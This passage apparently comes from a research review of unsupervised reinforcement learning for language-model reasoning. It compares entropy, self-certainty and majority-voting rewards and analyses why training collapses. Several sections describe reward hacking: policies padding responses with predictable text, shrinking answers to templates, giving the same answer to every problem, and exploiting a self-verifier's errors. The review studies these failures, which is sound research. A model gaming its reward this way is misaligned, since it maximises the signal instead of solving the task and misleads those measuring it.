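Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to the disappearance of transition words, such as "But", "Wait", "Suppose" and "Alternatively". These words often mark a point where the model checks a step or tries another approach. They tend to have high entropy, so a reward for low entropy discourages them. In their account, the untrained model is underconfident and uses tokens on needless checks. They think training removes those checks first and then removes necessary ones too.

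They counted 14 such words in responses to MATH-500 during training with self-certainty.

| Updates | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 60 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 80 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The words became rarer in all four models, but the timing fits the explanation poorly. In Qwen2.5-3B, most of the drop came in the first 20 updates, when accuracy was rising. In Qwen3-4B, their frequency rose slightly between updates 40 and 80, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.0% to 86.2%. One can fit both cases to the explanation by drawing the boundary between useful and wasteful words differently for each model, which makes the explanation hard to refute.

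The test is also weakened because Zhang and colleagues selected the words partly for their high entropy, so almost any successful reward for low entropy would make them less frequent. Showing that losing these words causes errors would require restoring them, or protecting them during training, and checking whether accuracy recovers.

The paper's main example of overconfidence is also ambiguous. After 80 updates with the token-level reward, Qwen3-1.7B answered the polynomial question with $-5x+3$. It chose a valid method and substituted every term correctly, but added the coefficients 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5 to get −5 instead of −13. A final check might have caught the mistake, but the correct response from update 40 didn't include one either.

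### Whether initial entropy predicts failure

Zhang and colleagues also claim that a model benefits from these rewards only if its entropy starts high. To test this, they mixed the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions and trained each mixture with self-certainty. Models with starting entropies between 0.489 and 0.828 improved clearly, while those at 0.436 and 0.377 improved little or not at all.

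Mixing weights is a good way to vary entropy within one model family, but it also changes how well the model follows instructions. A model that already boxes its answers has little to gain from better formatting, whatever its entropy. Zhang and colleagues call Qwen3-1.7B a base model, but He and colleagues identify it as the instruction-aligned version of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Its starting score of 27% on AIME 2025 supports the second description, so instruction tuning doesn't rule out large gains.

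He and colleagues reply that entropy can't be used to predict when a certainty reward will help or harm. They used majority voting to train two base models and, for each, a related model fine-tuned on worked examples. The base models started with higher entropy but collapsed sooner. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of responses whose reward agreed with the answer key fell almost to zero by update 200, while the share for the related fine-tuned model stayed above 80%. Llama-3.1-8B failed by update 40, and its fine-tuned counterpart improved for a while before it also collapsed. They conclude that falling entropy results from sharpening and that the outcome depends on whether the model's confidence matches correctness.

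The reply shows that high initial entropy doesn't protect a model from collapse. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that high-entropy models have more to gain at first, because a model can improve quickly and still collapse early. Majority voting also rewards agreement on an answer rather than directly rewarding predictable tokens, so these runs leave open whether initial entropy predicts failure under the averaged rewards that Zhang and colleagues used.

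## Controlled comparison on code: averaged rewards end both short and long

On mathematics, averaged entropy rewards made responses very long in one comparison and suddenly shorter in another. Jin and colleagues saw both outcomes on programming with the same model and rewards. After about one pass through the training problems, all four averaged rewards had cut responses to less than a sixth of their starting length. In longer runs, three of the four ended with responses close to the token limit.

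### One pass through the problems

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples. Pipis and colleagues had found that it already tended to loop under greedy decoding.

Jin and colleagues trained it on 6,753 competitive-programming problems. Each step used 64 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, so one pass took about 105 steps. Responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, and there was no KL penalty. The four certainty rewards were self-certainty, token-level entropy, trajectory-level entropy and probability disparity. A fifth run also used GRPO but rewarded programs for passing test cases.

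| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Test cases, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Thinking and reasoning tokens | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

Trajectory entropy here is presumably the negative of the average log-probability of the sampled tokens. If so, the typical probability of a sampled token rose from about 0.35 to between 0.81 and 0.90 under the certainty rewards.

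Averaging therefore did not prevent length collapse. Jin and colleagues didn't test a summed reward, so we don't know how much worse a sum would have been on these problems. They attribute the shortening to shorter responses earning higher certainty scores. That is true of a sum of log-probabilities, but cutting text raises an average only if the removed text is less certain than the rest. The removed text probably was less certain here, because the model reasons at length before it writes its final program, and exploratory reasoning likely involves more uncertain choices than writing out a finished plan.

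The short responses were also 17 to 30 times as repetitive. But Jin and colleagues don't define the repetition ratio, and "severe repetition" seems too strong for values of 0.03 or less. If the ratio is the share of repeated text, 0.03 means about 30 repeated tokens in a 1,000-token response. Some of the increase may come from the change in content. With most of the reasoning gone, code makes up more of the response, and code reuses the same names and constructions. The rise is still notable, because shortening alone would normally reduce repetition.

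The figures for reasoning tokens are also ambiguous, because the paper calls them a density in one place and a count in others. Either way, the total number of reasoning tokens fell. If the figures are counts, their frequency rose from about 2 per 1,000 tokens to at least 4. If the figures are densities, the number of reasoning tokens fell even faster than response length.

### Accuracy and the token limit

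On LiveCodeBench version 5, accuracy peaked at 16.6% with the token-level reward (step 30) and 15.1% with the trajectory-level reward (step 50). With the test-case reward, it was 15.4% at step 100. These differences are small given that, with four responses to each of the benchmark's 279 problems, sampling noise alone gives every score a standard error of up to 1.1 percentage points. Choosing the best of many checkpoints also inflates the peak scores.

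Part of the early benefit may have come from more responses finishing within the token limit. A mean of 7,300 tokens under a limit of 8,192 implies that many responses were cut off. If those that finished averaged 5,000 tokens, about 72% of all responses must have hit the limit. Moderate shortening would let more responses reach a complete program, even if the reasoning were no better. The test-case reward also shortened responses, but the shortening stopped well before the reasoning disappeared.

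Results with a 16,000-token limit support this explanation. At step 80, the model trained on test cases solved 17.9% of problems, compared with 14.7% for the trajectory-level reward and 14.0% for the token-level reward. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 30.8% at least once, while the other two solved 26.9% and 26.5%. The higher limit also raised the test-case model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 25.2% to 28.6%. The certainty-trained models no longer benefited from the higher limit at later checkpoints because they had stopped using the extra tokens.

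The disparity-trained model also got worse at mathematics, although none of its training problems were mathematical. Between steps 80 and 105, the number of AIME 2024 problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 23 (76.7%) to 18 (60.0%). Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that certainty rewards reinforce habits specific to programming, but a general loss of reasoning ability would also lower the score.

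They also tested whether certainty still separated right programs from wrong ones after 105 steps. Their measure is 1 if the model is more certain of every correct response than of any incorrect one, and 0 if it tends to be equally certain of both. The separation was weaker after training with any of the certainty rewards than after training with test cases, because certainty had risen for right and wrong programs alike. But the test appears to pool responses to different problems, so some of the separation may come from easy problems, on which a model is both confident and correct. GRPO compares responses to the same problem, and certainty could fail to separate right from wrong among those even if the pooled measure were high.

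### Changing one setting at a time

In an appendix, Jin and colleagues varied the number of rollouts, the KL penalty and the number of passes over each batch of rollouts. The default was 16 rollouts, no penalty and one pass. Each cell below gives the final response length in tokens and final accuracy on LiveCodeBench version 5.

| Reward | Default | 12 rollouts | 8 rollouts | KL weight 0.005 | Three passes |
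|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | 8,100; 13.9% | <1,400; 12.9% | <1,400; 13.1% | 1,038; 12.7% | 8,174; 8.3% |
| Trajectory-level entropy | 8,000; 13.9% | 1,080; 12.5% | 1,340; 14.1% | 1,170; 14.2% | 1,340; 13.2% |
| Probability disparity | 8,180; 13.3% | 950; 12.5% | 1,380; 13.4% | 1,170; 14.1% | 8,150; 14.2% |
| Self-certainty | 607; 9.3% | about 3,000; 14.2% | about 3,000; 14.6% | 1,460; 13.0% | short; 9.2% |

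The three rewards other than self-certainty ended in maximum-length collapse with 16 rollouts per group and in short responses with 8 or 12. Jin and colleagues suggest that the strength of the gradient signal determines whether responses become long or short. A more specific explanation from the formal analysis is that a larger group is more likely to contain a loop and gives a lone loop a larger advantage.

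Runs with the KL penalty also ended with short responses, at similar or slightly higher accuracy for two of the rewards. With three passes per batch, accuracy under the token-level entropy reward peaked at 15.8% by step 20 and then fell to 8.3%, with responses of about 8,174 tokens. But under the test-case reward, three passes raised accuracy to 17.8% and shortened responses to about 3,600 tokens, though that run also specified a clip ratio of 10, so the extra passes may not be the only cause.

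Most of the policies whose responses ran long could still program. At a mean length of 8,100 tokens, accuracy was still 13.9%. If the responses that finished averaged 1,000 tokens, only about 1% of responses finished. Assuming that test responses were as long as training ones, nearly all the correct programs must have come from responses that ran to the limit. The policy presumably wrote a complete program and then kept generating text, much like the padded response in the formal analysis. The appendix doesn't plot the repetition ratio for these runs, so it is unclear how repetitive the extra text was.

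Temperature made less difference. The results from Jin and colleagues give little support for their recommendation to sample at a high temperature. Across the four rewards, runs at temperature 1.2 finished between 11.0% and 12.1%, and runs at 0.8 finished between 12.8% and 13.4%. Peaks were about the same at both temperatures, so a high temperature offers no clear advantage even with early stopping.

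### One setting with two reported lengths

The default column contradicts the main results. For what appears to be the same setting, the main text reports at most 1,049 tokens at step 100, while the appendix reports that length rose from about 7,290 tokens to 8,000 or more. These are probably the same runs, because both report peaks of 16.6% at step 30 for the token-level reward and 15.1% at step 50 for the trajectory-level reward.

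The two accounts would be consistent if responses first became short and later grew to the limit. The appendix's long responses come from step 160 for token-level entropy, 170 for trajectory-level entropy and 150 for probability disparity, well after the main text's measurements. Checkpoints from step 105 still had trajectory entropies of 0.08 to 0.13, whereas the long responses had values near zero. According to the appendix, runs at all three temperatures, including the default of 1, ended with short responses. That result would also fit this sequence if the runs or the comparison stopped around step 100.

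Sorting the runs with reported values by entropy gives a clear pattern:

| Run | Final trajectory entropy | Final response length |
|---|---|---|
| Probability disparity, KL penalty | 0.318 | 1,170 |
| Trajectory-level, KL penalty | 0.145 | 1,170 |
| Trajectory-level, three temperatures | 0.12–0.14 | 1,000–1,300 |
| Trajectory-level, three passes | 0.047 | 1,340 |
| Probability disparity, three passes | 0.014 | 8,150 |
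| Token-level, three passes | 0.007 | 8,174 |
| Trajectory-level, default | 0.006 | about 8,000 |
| Probability disparity, default | 0.005 | 8,180 |

Extra passes should push a policy further in the same number of steps, and two of the three-pass runs had reached the limit by steps 79 to about 103. But the table doesn't show the order of events. A long loop lowers the average entropy by itself, so near-zero entropy may result from the length, and the policy may never have gone through a short phase.

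The reward allows such a reversal. If a 900-token response had an average log-probability of −0.13, and the policy extended it to 8,192 tokens with text averaging −0.001, the average would rise to about −0.015. A policy that has collapsed to short responses can therefore still increase its reward by padding them. It may also become more likely to sample loops, because sampling from a nearly certain policy resembles greedy decoding, under which this model was already prone to loop.

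Runs may go through a short phase and then a long one, but this is still a hypothesis. The text describes length only at the beginning and end of the long runs, and the two sets of results could also come from separate runs that happened to behave differently.

This uncertainty also affects the conclusion about rollouts. In the self-certainty experiments, the run with 16 rollouts lasted 200 steps, while those with 12 and 8 lasted 70 and 80. By the end, the 16-rollout run had sampled five times as many responses as the 8-rollout run. Jin and colleagues don't state how long the runs with fewer rollouts lasted for the other three rewards. Those runs may have ended with short responses because they used fewer rollouts or because they stopped before the long phase. Running all three group sizes to step 170, with several random seeds, would separate the two explanations.

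Rollout count probably does affect how quickly responses shorten. Under self-certainty, responses had fallen below 1,000 tokens by step 90 with 16 rollouts, but were still around 3,000 tokens at step 80 with 8.

### Returning to test cases after collapse

A certainty reward could still be useful if it prepared a model for ordinary training, which would then need fewer test cases. Jin and colleagues took checkpoints from the certainty runs and trained them for 40 more steps with the test-case reward. The accuracy figures below are the best reported for each restart.

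| First reward | Restart from step 50 | Restart from step 105 | Trajectory entropy at step 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% | 0.14 |
| Token-level entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% | 0.13 |
| Probability disparity | 14.6% | 14.2% | 0.13 |
| Trajectory-level entropy | 14.3% | 13.9% | 0.08 |

After token-level entropy and probability disparity, GRPO runs restarted from late checkpoints finished within half a point of those restarted from early ones and were still improving. Only the late restarts from self-certainty and trajectory-level entropy went badly, with the trajectory-level run falling back from 13.9% to 12.9%. The main text's claim that GRPO could not recover from late checkpoints under any of the rewards is therefore too strong.

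Jin and colleagues blame low entropy, since GRPO has nothing to compare when a policy always writes the same response. This makes sense for the trajectory-level run, which started with the lowest entropy. It doesn't explain the self-certainty run, which started with slightly more entropy than the two runs that recovered and still did worst.

The early restarts came close to the 15.4% that training on test cases alone reached in 100 steps. This suggests that certainty training reduces the number of test cases needed, but the fairer comparison is with a model trained on test cases for just 40 steps from the beginning. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the 50 steps of certainty training contributed nothing.

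### Training on the benchmark itself

In another experiment, Jin and colleagues applied the four rewards directly to the 279 LiveCodeBench problems, without using the tests. Collapse came later, and response length fell sharply around step 70. At step 50, the model trained with the trajectory-level reward solved 80% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 attempts, but performance then declined. Accuracy on the benchmark dropped from 16% to 10% with self-certainty and stayed near 14% with token-level entropy. The repetition ratio reached 0.18 with probability disparity, far above the values in the main runs, and stayed below 0.05 with the other rewards.

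The delay is hard to interpret because the reported settings are inconsistent. Three passes through 279 problems in batches of 64 would take about 13 steps, but the results extend to step 136. Either the model saw each problem about 30 times or the batches were much smaller. Smaller batches would mean less data per step, which could explain the slower collapse even if training on a small, specialised set didn't help. He et al. avoided collapse when they trained on 40 competition problems, but they used majority voting.

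### Larger models and a random reward

In the remaining experiments, Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a longer limit and on two larger models. They added a random reward as a baseline for two of the models. The table gives accuracy on LiveCodeBench version 5.

| Model | Training limit | Best certainty reward | Test cases | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 16,000 | 14.5% (disparity) | 18.5% | 15.2% |
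| Qwen3-4B | 16,000 | 41.5% (self-certainty) | 34.6% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 8,000 | 17.1% (disparity) | 22.1% | 15.5% |

On the smallest model, none of the four certainty rewards beat the random reward. Training with the random reward also gave better results than all four on the AIME problems, with a score of 27.5% on the 2024 exam. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the certainty rewards roughly matched the random reward, and all four again led to shorter, more repetitive responses. A KL penalty slowed the fall in entropy on this model but did little for accuracy.

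Qwen3-4B is the exception. Self-certainty beat test cases by almost seven points, and its lead lasted until training ended at step 105. Responses also stayed comparatively long under self-certainty and token-level entropy. Jin and colleagues attribute the result to greater model capacity, but the larger 7-billion-parameter model collapsed like the smallest one. The advantage was also confined to one set of problems, since on LiveCodeBench version 6, which contains newer problems, self-certainty scored 26.3% and test cases 26.5%.

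### The conflict over self-certainty

Under the default settings, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with 9.3% accuracy when trained on self-certainty, the lowest of the four rewards. He and colleagues had found the opposite on mathematics, where self-certainty declined more slowly than the entropy rewards. Both studies use the same reward, so something else must explain the different results.

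Unequal run lengths exaggerate the difference a little, since Jin and colleagues trained with self-certainty for 200 steps but report results for the other rewards at steps 150 to 170. Tuning may matter too, since they used one set of default settings, while He and colleagues tuned the settings for each reward. But self-certainty also declined most when the model trained on the benchmark itself, so its poor result is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

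The difference between programming and mathematics is not a sufficient explanation either. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained four models on mathematics with self-certainty as the reward. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, fell to 0% on GSM8K. The smallest model's responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100 and turned into fixed templates. The fourth model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which He and colleagues also used, declined much more gently. Its GSM8K accuracy peaked at 76.0% at step 40 and was still 61.5% at step 200.

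The starting model therefore seems to matter more than the subject. The results on code split the same way, with the two models that collapsed under self-certainty derived from Qwen2.5 and the one that did well a Qwen3 model. It is unknown why the Qwen3 models are more resistant, and model family may not explain every failure. Joarder and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, which may have sped up the collapse, but Jin and colleagues saw self-certainty collapse at a third of that rate.

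## Tests of remedies: what delays collapse and what changes the reward

Researchers have tried to prevent collapse by changing the training settings, the number of training problems or the reward. Changes to the settings have mostly delayed it. Training on few problems stayed stable for as long as He and colleagues ran it, but they tested this with majority voting, not an entropy reward. A new reward can prevent one exploit, such as padding, but the rewards tested so far still allow other exploits.

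### Training settings

He et al. tested majority voting and four certainty rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, varying four settings one at a time. The defaults were temperature 1, one update per batch of 64 prompts, 8 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty.

| Change from default | Majority voting | Both entropy rewards | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.2 | Stable for longer, lower peak accuracy | Much later collapse | Entropy stayed high, lower accuracy |
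| Smaller mini-batches | Collapse within 20 steps at the smallest size | Earlier collapse | Little effect |
| KL penalty | Collapse about 40 steps later | Slightly better label accuracy, still collapsed | Little effect |
| 16 or 32 rollouts | Collapse within about 220 or 180 steps | Earlier collapse | Little effect |

The probability reward responded much like the entropy rewards, except that the KL penalty did even less for it.

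A higher temperature helped the entropy rewards most, possibly because it breaks up loops. In the earlier example of a 100-token loop whose tokens each have probability 0.999, the chance of leaving the loop during one pass rises from about 10% at temperature 1 to 27% at 1.2. Fewer outputs then stay in a loop, but those that do still get a high reward, which would explain why the higher temperature only delayed collapse. On code, Jin and colleagues found no clear benefit from the same temperature.

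The mini-batch result has two possible explanations. With a mini-batch of one prompt, the software makes 64 updates from each batch of rollouts instead of one. He and colleagues attribute the result to stale rewards, because by the later updates the policy has moved away from the one that produced the votes. The other possible explanation is that the policy is updated more often. Twenty steps contain 1,280 updates, while majority voting with the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps of one update each, so the two runs lasted for a similar number of updates. Stale rewards may therefore not be the main problem, although the comparison is rough because an update from one prompt is noisier than one from 64.

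More rollouts brought collapse forward, even though they should make a majority vote more reliable. He et al. suggest that a larger group also pushes the model harder towards the majority answer. For the entropy rewards, another possible reason is that larger groups reinforce loops more strongly.

With majority voting, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 delayed collapse by 40 steps but made training more erratic. In the code study, runs with the same weight ended with short responses rather than responses that reached the token limit, so the penalty may affect how a run fails even when it doesn't prevent failure.

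Stopping training early is the simplest remedy, but it requires knowing when to stop. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, which requires correct answers for the validation problems. The Model Collapse Step, which He and colleagues propose for choosing which models to train, is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Computing it also requires correct answers, contrary to what they say, because they define reward accuracy as agreement between the majority-voting reward and the reward from the answer key.

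### Training on fewer problems

He and colleagues also trained with majority voting on random subsets of DAPO-17k, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run made 600 updates with 32 problems each, so the policy saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The pattern held across three random seeds for the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems.

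They think a small set of problems lets the model memorise answers without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the policy's divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

These divergence figures are probably averages per token, although the printed formula measures divergence over whole responses. In the 32-problem run, the majority-voting reward rose to nearly 1. If the majority answers had started with an average share of 50%, that rise alone would require a whole-response divergence of at least 0.69, well above the reported 0.057. Over a 1,000-token response, 0.057 per token adds up to 57, so the change may not be small. The difference between the two runs still fits the explanation, but it could be a result of collapse as well as a cause.

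Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more specific explanation, also for majority voting. In the simplest version, each problem has two possible answers, and the policy's preference on problem $i$ is a logit

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only that problem. All problems share $v$, which might represent a habit of preferring a particular number, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly that habit affects each answer. Collapse then develops as follows:

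1. Majority voting pushes each problem towards its current favourite answer. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ receives a push from every problem.
2. If half the problems favour each answer, their pushes on $v$ initially cancel.
3. Random sampling upsets this balance slightly. While most problems are undecided, with less than about 79% probability on the favourite answer, the shared shift grows.
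4. Problems that have settled on an answer resist the shift. But with more problems, each takes longer to settle, so the shift has more time to grow. If it grows large enough, every problem ends up with the same answer.

For groups of three rollouts, the average push on a problem whose favourite answer has probability $p$ is

$$F(p)=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This reaches its maximum, $F^*=0.096$, at the 79% boundary. In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely when the number of problems exceeded roughly

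$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^*/F(p_0)\big]},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability of the favourite answer. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $p_0=0.62$, the logarithm is about 0.51 and the threshold is about 510 problems. The simulations gave 536. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the predicted threshold to about a quarter. The similarity to He and colleagues' threshold, somewhere between 128 and 512, means little because Ding didn't measure $\lambda$ in a pretrained language model.

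Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version's architecture cancelled any shift common to all problems, and that version never collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, almost every run collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse.

Predicting the failure was harder. A simulation calibrated on the untrained network was right in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. One network that was expected to almost never collapse did so in 17 of 42 runs. Ding attributes part of the error to changes in the coupling during training, but those changes were small in this kind of network.

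The theory suggests rewarding variety among the answers to different problems. In the simple model, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, the two answers stayed balanced, but the network chose between them by a rule unrelated to the task, and accuracy fell to chance.

A small training set may protect less under an entropy reward than under majority voting. With majority voting, problems that favour different answers initially push the shared parameter in opposite directions. If padding raises an entropy reward on every problem, all the problems push the policy towards padding from the first update. Not all of the single-problem runs by He and colleagues with the trajectory-level reward ended in loops, but Jin and colleagues' runs on 279 programming problems still collapsed. Neither experiment varied the number of problems.

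### Penalties for repetition, length and missing answers

A penalty can target a specific exploit. In the example from the formal analysis, a penalty might target padding, because the averaged log-probability reward was −1.0 for the 5-token short answer, −0.5 for the 100-token solution and −0.059 for the 1,000-token padded response.

A repetition penalty could subtract a weight times the share of repeated tokens. That share is 0.9 in the padded response, so a weight above 0.49 would give the solution a higher reward than the padded response. But a policy could pad with easy, non-repetitive text. Adding 900 such tokens at −0.05 each would give an average of −0.095 and incur no penalty. The appended problems that Zhao and colleagues observed are a real example of such padding. A repetition penalty also doesn't discourage short answers.

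A length penalty could subtract $cT/8192$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. The solution then ranks first for any $c$ between about 4 and 43. No partial length normalisation could achieve this in this example. But the ranking depends on the short answer being uncertain. If training raised the short answer's average to −0.01, it would rank above the solution at every value of $c$.

A third option is to give the lowest possible reward to any response without a final answer. This blocks loops that never reach one. The padded response still passes because it contains a complete solution before the padding starts. Requiring the policy to stop immediately after its answer would prevent this padding, but a short, confident guess would still satisfy that requirement and avoid both penalties.

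None of the experiments described here combines a repetition penalty with an entropy reward. He et al. mention R-Zero, in which one model writes problems and another learns to solve them from majority voting. R-Zero does use a repetition penalty, but to encourage variety among the problems.

### Penalising long and uncertain responses

The evidence on length penalties is more direct. Zhang, Cheng and Chu compared five rewards that treat length and uncertainty differently. They trained on DAPO-17k with a limit of 4K tokens per response. The table gives the accuracy of two Qwen3 models over all the problems in six mathematics benchmarks.

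| Reward | Effect of length | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 42.7% | 41.0% |
| Correct answers | – | 51.0% | 62.6% |
| Averaged token entropy | None | 51.2% | 55.7% |
| Summed token entropy | Strong penalty | 52.2% | 60.7% |
| Summed Rényi entropy | Weaker penalty | 52.1% | 59.9% |
| Length alone | Strong penalty | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Summed collision probability | Favours length | Collapsed | Collapsed |

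Collision probability is the sum of the squared token probabilities at a position, and the Rényi reward uses its logarithm. When two tokens have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the penalty is 0.020 under the Rényi reward and 0.056 under ordinary entropy, so the Rényi reward penalizes extra predictable tokens less. A reward that sums collision probability without the logarithm favors longer responses, because every token adds a positive amount. Accuracy fell from the start of training with this reward.

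The best of the five rewards was the negative of the token count divided by the limit, and it contained no measure of certainty. GRPO's normalisation removes the effect of that division, so the update reinforced the shorter responses in each group regardless of their content.

Much of the length reward's gain probably came from more answers finishing within the token limit. Both models used a thinking mode that produces long reasoning. Without any training, raising the limit from 4K to 8K tokens increased the share of problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in five attempts from 53.4% to 67.5%. Training with the length reward at the 4K limit raised the share to 71.5%. Zhang, Cheng and Chu suspected that the tight limit explained the length reward's lead, so they also trained with an 8K limit. At that limit, the Rényi reward scored highest at 68.9%, followed by length alone at 67.8%, summed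 entropy at 67.7% and averaged entropy at 64.8%.

The length bias that averaging removes was therefore useful in these runs. The bias isn't a lasting remedy, because an empty response would earn the highest possible length reward. All the rewards computed without correct answers eventually caused collapse, and the scores above come from the best checkpoint before collapse.

The results also depended on the starting model. On a Llama model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's output, all the rewards except collision probability brought brief gains of less than one point before training collapsed. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every reward of this kind lowered accuracy from the start, while training with correct answers raised it from 24.9% to 26.4%.

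### Rewarding agreement between answers

Majority voting does not use token probabilities, so padding a response with predictable text or shortening it does not raise the reward unless the final answer changes. This removes the direct incentive for both repetition collapse and length collapse, although averaging in the GRPO loss can still affect length. Majority voting works only where software can extract and compare answers, which is easier for mathematics than for open-ended tasks.

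The vote can still reinforce a wrong answer. If 40% of a policy's responses give one wrong answer and 30% give the right one, training will usually favour the wrong one. To test an extreme case, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the original model's most common answer was wrong and appeared in more than 40% of 64 responses. During training, each vote used only 8 responses, so one or two votes were right in the first steps. After 100 steps, every vote was wrong and the policy was converging on the wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 nevertheless improved.

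Improvement after training on wrong answers can't come from learning those answers. It may come from better formatting or more decisive choices on other problems, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The training also left the model confidently wrong on the 32 training problems, which would matter to a user who cared about them.

Sometimes the majority answer improves during training. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority voting on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Its responses were then correct 68.1% of the time on average, whereas a vote among 1,024 of the original model's responses had scored only 50.8%. If the majority answers had never changed, as Theorem 1 assumes, the trained model couldn't have beaten the original vote. Some must have changed from wrong to right, perhaps because training on one problem helped with others.

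With longer training on many problems, a policy can exploit the vote by giving the same answer to every problem. According to Ding, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reported this. If every response ends in "7", every vote is unanimous and the average reward is maximal. GRPO then makes no further reward-driven updates, so the reward would not correct the policy.

Another variant, Co-Reward, also counts votes on a rephrased version of the question. This should penalise answers that depend on the wording, but a policy that always answers "7" would match the majority in both votes.

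### Checking the answer

Checking whether an answer works is often easier than finding it. He et al. tested this idea on Countdown puzzles, in which the model must use arithmetic operations to combine given numbers into a target. They used 4,000 puzzles for training and 1,000 for validation.

The model first wrote an expression. It then checked, in a separate prompt, whether the expression used each number exactly once and reached the target. This verdict was the reward. Self-verification gave much higher validation accuracy than the trajectory-level entropy reward on both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. Because the checking prompt contained only the final expression, repetition or brevity in the model's reasoning couldn't directly affect the verdict.

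He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, but the verifier is still the model. Unlike a calculator's results, its verdicts can be wrong and can change with training. Their agreement with the true results fell around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Agreement then recovered and stabilised above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The recovery is encouraging, but a verifier that always gave the same verdict would also agree with the truth half the time if half the expressions were correct.

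The wording of the verification prompt also mattered. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of two prompts, which told it to reject missing or invalid expressions immediately and not to look for a new one. The instruction-tuned version improved with both, from above 60% accuracy to above 80%. Self-verification therefore depends on the model's existing ability to follow checking instructions.

Using a separate model as the judge avoids some of this dependence. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) asked a judge whether a solution was right and based the reward on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Before training, they tested how often different scores ranked a right solution above a wrong one. With Gemma3-12B as the judge, the yes/no score ranked 85.0% of pairs from GSM8K correctly. The average likelihood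 the same model gave the solution's tokens, which resembles a trajectory-level entropy reward from an outside scorer, ranked only 49.5% correctly. The gap was much smaller with Qwen3-8B, at 88.0% against 81.5%.

Qwen3-8B, used as a judge, ranked 93.0% of pairs correctly with its yes/no score on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, but a 350-million-parameter model trained on that score alone still collapsed. When Shen and colleagues gave half the weight to a reward for correct answers on labelled problems, the same model reached 41.8%, barely above the 41.4% it reached with the labelled problems alone. A 125-million-parameter model gained more from the combination, reaching 47.0% compared with 40.1%.
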